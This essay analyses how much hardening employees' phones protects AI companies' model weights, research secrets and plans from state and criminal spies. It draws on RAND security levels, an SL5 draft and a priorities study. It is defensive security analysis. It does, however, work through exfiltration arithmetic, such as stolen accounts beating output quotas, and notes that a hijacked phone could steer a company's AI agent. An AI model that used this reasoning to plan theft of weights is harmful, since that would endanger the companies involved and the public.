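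RAND's SL5 measure for protecting key people aims to make them harder to threaten or extort. It doesn't mention their phones, but an intelligence officer advising a chief scientist on how to avoid blackmail would presumably ask about the phone.

### Working as if the phone were already hacked

A company can also plan as if some staff phones are already hacked. RAND recommends this from SL3 upwards, where defenders should assume that an attacker has access nobody expected. It says SL3's defences against insiders also reduce the risk from someone who breaks into an employee's devices. A dishonest researcher and a spy using that researcher's login look much the same in a server's records, so a measure that stops one often stops the other.

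SL2 requires staff to use a hardware security key for any work that touches the weights, and to use it again about every minute. A spy who copies a session token from a phone therefore has very little time to use it. This works only if the key is separate from the phone. Phones can store passkeys that do the same job, and if a company accepts those, its logins can depend on the phone again.

At SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, no more than 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. In a company of 2,000 people, a randomly chosen phone would belong to one of those 100 people one time in 20. A spy who knows their names can target them directly, so the list of names also needs protection.

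**Two-person approval.** At least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code at SL3. Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each full copy of the weights. Suppose staff give these approvals on their phones, and a spy has the same invented chances of getting into a phone as before, 0.8 for an ordinary one and 0.2 for a hardened one. The spy's chance of controlling two phones is then 0.64 if both are ordinary and 0.04 if both are hardened. Hardening divides the chance by 16, compared with four when one person can approve alone. The real difference is probably smaller, since an attack that works on one phone often works on another of the same model. If the two people approve with security keys on their laptops, their phones don't matter.

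RAND's SL4 requires changes to the code that controls access to the weights to wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' devices can't propose and approve a harmful change overnight.

At SL3, interfaces to the weights must resist copying, so even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. They can use a reviewed program that accepts text and returns only the model's answer, or a few tightly defined training functions. They can also run any code on a system that caps how much data comes out, or work freely on an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a device.

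**Output limits.** RAND gives the example of a researcher who may take 1 gigabyte a month out of the protected system. Copying a 1-terabyte model would take that researcher about 83 years, but 50 researchers working together, or one spy with 50 stolen accounts, would need only 20 months. The useful part of a model may be much smaller than the whole file, since a thief can store each number less precisely and might need only some of them. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is a tenth or less of the actual one. At a tenth, 50 accounts could finish in two months.

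The SL4 limit is stricter. Hardware caps the total data leaving the system through all connections, for example at 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to take the whole model and two years to take a tenth of it, by which time the model would be out of date.

Hardening phones adds very little protection for the weights at a company that has all these measures. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, and testers check each one assuming the other has failed completely. A company can test phones the same way, by giving testers full control of a researcher's phone. If they can reach the weights, the company has a weakness that hardening phones would hide but not fix.

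### Conversations, plans and people

The same approach protects algorithmic secrets and messages much less. RAND left model architectures and source code out of its study, partly because many more people need to know an architecture.

Output limits are the clearest example of a measure that protects model weights but not written plans. A quota of one gigabyte a month that would make a thief wait 83 years for the weights would let out all of a research group's written plans at once, because a gigabyte holds roughly 300,000 pages of plain text. Two-person approval doesn't help either, since a company can't ask a colleague to approve every message that someone reads. A security key protects the login, but spyware can read a message once the owner has opened it.

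A company that assumes phones are hacked has to keep the conversations it wants to protect off them. It can remove company chat from phones, leave phones outside sensitive meetings and set messages to delete themselves after a week. It can also divide a project so that no single person's messages describe all of it. These measures work, but they slow people down. An engineer on call at night needs some way to receive alerts, and researchers who lose the approved chat app may start using an unapproved one.

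A company can move its training plans to a locked room, but it can't do the same with evidence of an engineer's debts or family quarrels, which will stay on a personal phone. Hardening that phone and advising the engineer about what to keep on it are among the few measures available.

### Controlled rooms and vetted staff in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft takes the assumption much further than any company is likely to now. Thiergart and colleagues ran workshops for nine months with a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from the leading AI companies. They want a company to be able to put SL5 protection in place within six months of deciding it is needed.

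Their design puts the company's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights sit in separate enclaves inside that network, where a physical limit on outgoing data is the last barrier. Every computer that can reach protected information, whether in a data centre or a San Francisco research office, must be in a room built to American government standards for intelligence work, with soundproofed walls and usually no windows.

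The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from these rooms, which rules out phones. The rules also apply to research, so a researcher could no longer discuss a protected training method in a chat app on the way home, and a spy who hacked the phone would find much less on it.

The draft contains no rules about phones outside the controlled rooms. This is weak evidence of how much its authors value phone hardening, because this first version covers only measures that a company has to plan years ahead. They write that SL5 will need many other controls.

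Thiergart and colleagues also propose five tiers of staff vetting. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for American security clearances. Interviews with the person and their referees begin at the fourth tier. Staff in the third tier must report foreign contacts, those in the fourth must give notice of travel, and those in the fifth accept restrictions after they leave. Only fifth-tier staff may enter the controlled rooms without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

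The authors doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to counter a top-priority state operation, partly because it can't search government intelligence files. They list this as an open question and suggest that governments may have to help. Until they do, the insider route will probably stay open to an OC5 attacker even at a company that follows the draft, which limits what phone hardening can achieve against that attacker.

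### Priorities for the whole field

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranks 68 possible projects. The researchers began with five interviews and a list of 60 projects. Fourteen experts at a workshop, seven of them from industry, added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted how many organisations were already working on it.

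The researchers then converted the ratings, so that a 5 counted as 100, a 4 as 10, a 3 as 1, a 2 as 0 and a 1 as minus 10. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | Hub of AI security resources |
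| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier security testing |
| 3 | Permissions for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Analysis of AI agents as attackers |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
| 7 | Methods for auditing AI companies | Technical security standards |
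| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for weights | Analysis of AI's effects on society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | Standard terms |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Government-supported background checks |

Neither top-ten list includes a project on staff phones or other personal devices. Confidential computing, ranked fourth in importance, uses hardware that decrypts data only inside a protected area of the chip, where only approved code can run.

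The ranking is a poor guide to what one company should do next, because the experts were choosing projects for governments, researchers and the whole industry, not steps a single company can take, such as switching on Lockdown Mode. The formula also favours neglected work. A project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 4 has a cost-effectiveness of 10 if nobody else is working on it, but only 1 if nine organisations are. Apple, Google and many security firms already work on phone security, so another project on it would score badly, even though a company can benefit from their work at almost no cost.

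Converting the ratings this way also gives the top rating far more weight than the others. A project that two experts both rate 4 has an average importance of 10, while one rated 5 and 1 averages 45. Phone hardening may well be a cheap, moderately useful measure that nobody thinks essential, and such a measure would score badly.

Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and two of them are co-founders who own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for top-tier testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and auditing methods ranked seventh for importance. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, whose tools monitor AI agents. Gekker and colleagues disclosed these interests, and RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers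 before they assessed the paper. The interests might have raised the rankings of measures involving testing and agents, but they don't explain why phones are missing.

Some of the highest-ranked projects would still help with phone attacks. A company that found spyware on a researcher's phone could warn its rivals to check their own staff's phones. The experts scored government intelligence sharing 46.75 for importance, just below the top-ranked deterrence strategy at 46.89. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is targeting a company's staff long before anyone finds evidence on a phone.

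Gekker and colleagues warn that an attacker who can direct a company's AI agent has a capable helper inside its systems, sometimes with very broad permissions. If researchers can instruct such an agent from their phones, a spy who controls one of those phones may be able to use the agent to act on company systems, as well as read messages. Giving agents narrow permissions, which is third on the importance list, would limit the damage from any hacked device.

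### Closing gaps when experts disagree about priorities

RAND claims that strength against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another, which implies that phones need attention too and seems to rule out ranking measures. But a company can't do everything at once, and the experts disagreed about where to begin. They agreed more on which measures belonged in each benchmark than on which mattered most, and they disagreed more at the higher levels.

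The experts disagreed widely about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, staff phones need only quick updates and a rule against connecting unsafe ones. If the second group is right, neither hardening phones nor any other measure can protect the weights from an OC5 attacker.

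Experts also disagreed about measures that would limit the damage from a hacked phone. Some said that weights can't be secure unless far fewer people have access to them, perhaps only the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Some called output limits incredibly useful, while others said they don't work and would seriously hamper legitimate users. A company that leaves out these measures depends more on the security of each employee's devices, so phone hardening matters more to it.

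The claim that one security measure can't make up for the lack of another is most convincing for measures that block only one route. Hardening phones doesn't prevent bribery, for example, and vetting staff doesn't fix a weak firewall. But a limit on how much data can leave the lab's systems applies however the thief got in, so it nearly makes up for gaps elsewhere, at least in protecting weights. It doesn't stop someone from training a cheaper imitation on the model's ordinary answers, which RAND lists as a separate route.

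Experts overwhelmingly agreed on two measures, confidential computing for model weights and modern, well-run basic systems that let a security team see and control what happens on the company's devices and networks. These systems help protect phones directly, because a company that doesn't know which phones connect to its accounts can't require them to be up to date.

### Cost and delay

Phone measures look much better when the comparison includes time.

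| Measure | Time needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt updates and Lockdown Mode | Days | Staff inconvenience |
| Hardware security keys | Weeks | Buying keys and replacing lost ones |
| A company phone for every employee | More than two years after its breach at LastPass | Phones and support |
| SL3 security team | Time to recruit at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of staff if that is more | Salaries |
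| Secure AI chips | Years, since makers have to design the protection in | Influence over chip makers, and testing |
| Isolated network and controlled rooms | Years; the SL5 draft aims at 2028 or 2029 | Construction and slower research |

If a company starts building controlled rooms today, its staff will discuss its research on ordinary phones for years before the rooms are ready. Hardening those phones gives some protection in the meantime. RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before paying for the next, but to begin slow measures early if they need several levels within a few years. A company can harden phones and build the rooms at the same time, since the two use different budgets and people.

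Most of the cost of phone hardening is staff time. If Lockdown Mode and tighter app rules took each person an hour a month, and an hour were worth $200, the lost time would cost $4.8 million a year for 2,000 employees, much more than the software. For the 100 people who know the most valuable methods, it would cost $240,000. These figures are invented, but they support requiring updates from everyone and keeping the more awkward restrictions for people whose phones hold something a state would want.

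### What AI companies have said they do

In 2024, several leading companies had policies that matched security to how dangerous a model was, but RAND noted that they had not yet defined concrete plans for the security measures. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on data leaving the systems that hold them. Its policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders and states that targeted the company specifically from the threats this level of protection was meant to stop. Anthropic and Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, also wrote a design paper on confidential computing that year.

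OpenAI's reported changes went further towards protecting ideas. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had moved much of its technology onto offline computers and restricted who could discuss sensitive projects, even inside the office. Restricting these discussions also reduces what a spy can learn from any one phone.

Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief among the contributors to their draft, though they note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The two chiefs' involvement suggests that their companies take top-tier state attackers seriously, but it doesn't commit the companies to building anything.

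Companies have good reason not to publish which staff use Lockdown Mode or how often they check phones for spyware, because a spy could use that information. Outsiders can therefore learn more from companies' public statements about how they protect model weights than about how they protect phones.

### Where phone hardening ranks by attacker and asset

The ranking below is the author's reading of the evidence, not an expert panel's. "High" means phone hardening should be among the first measures taken, and "low" means several others should come before it.

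| Attacker | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets | Communications and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | Low: security keys and server-only storage do more | Medium: after security keys | High: prompt updates are usually enough |
| OC3, criminal group | Low: after security keys and access limits | Medium: after limits on who can open documents | High: criminals reuse phone attacks that updates block |
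| OC3, insider acting alone | None | None | None |
| OC4 | Low: after output limits and two-person approval | Medium: after document limits and secure chat servers | High: together with laptops and email |
| OC5 | Very low: other routes remain open | Low: keeping secrets off phones matters more | Medium: may delay or expose the attacker |

Phone hardening is most useful against an OC4 operation that wants a company's messages and plans. Such an operation has other targets and a limited budget, so a well-protected phone may be enough to make it choose another target. Once an attacker is in the phone, no later barrier, such as an output limit, protects the messages.

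The rankings for weights assume that the company already uses hardware security keys. If staff approve logins on their phones, phone hardening rises to medium against OC3 and OC4 attackers until the company replaces that method. The rankings for algorithmic secrets depend on what staff discuss on their phones. If a company keeps research chat off phones and doesn't allow them in research meetings, phone hardening drops to low.

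The ranking for communications would fall at a company with poorly protected email, because a spy could more easily read the same messages in email. It would rise again if staff moved their sensitive conversations to Signal.
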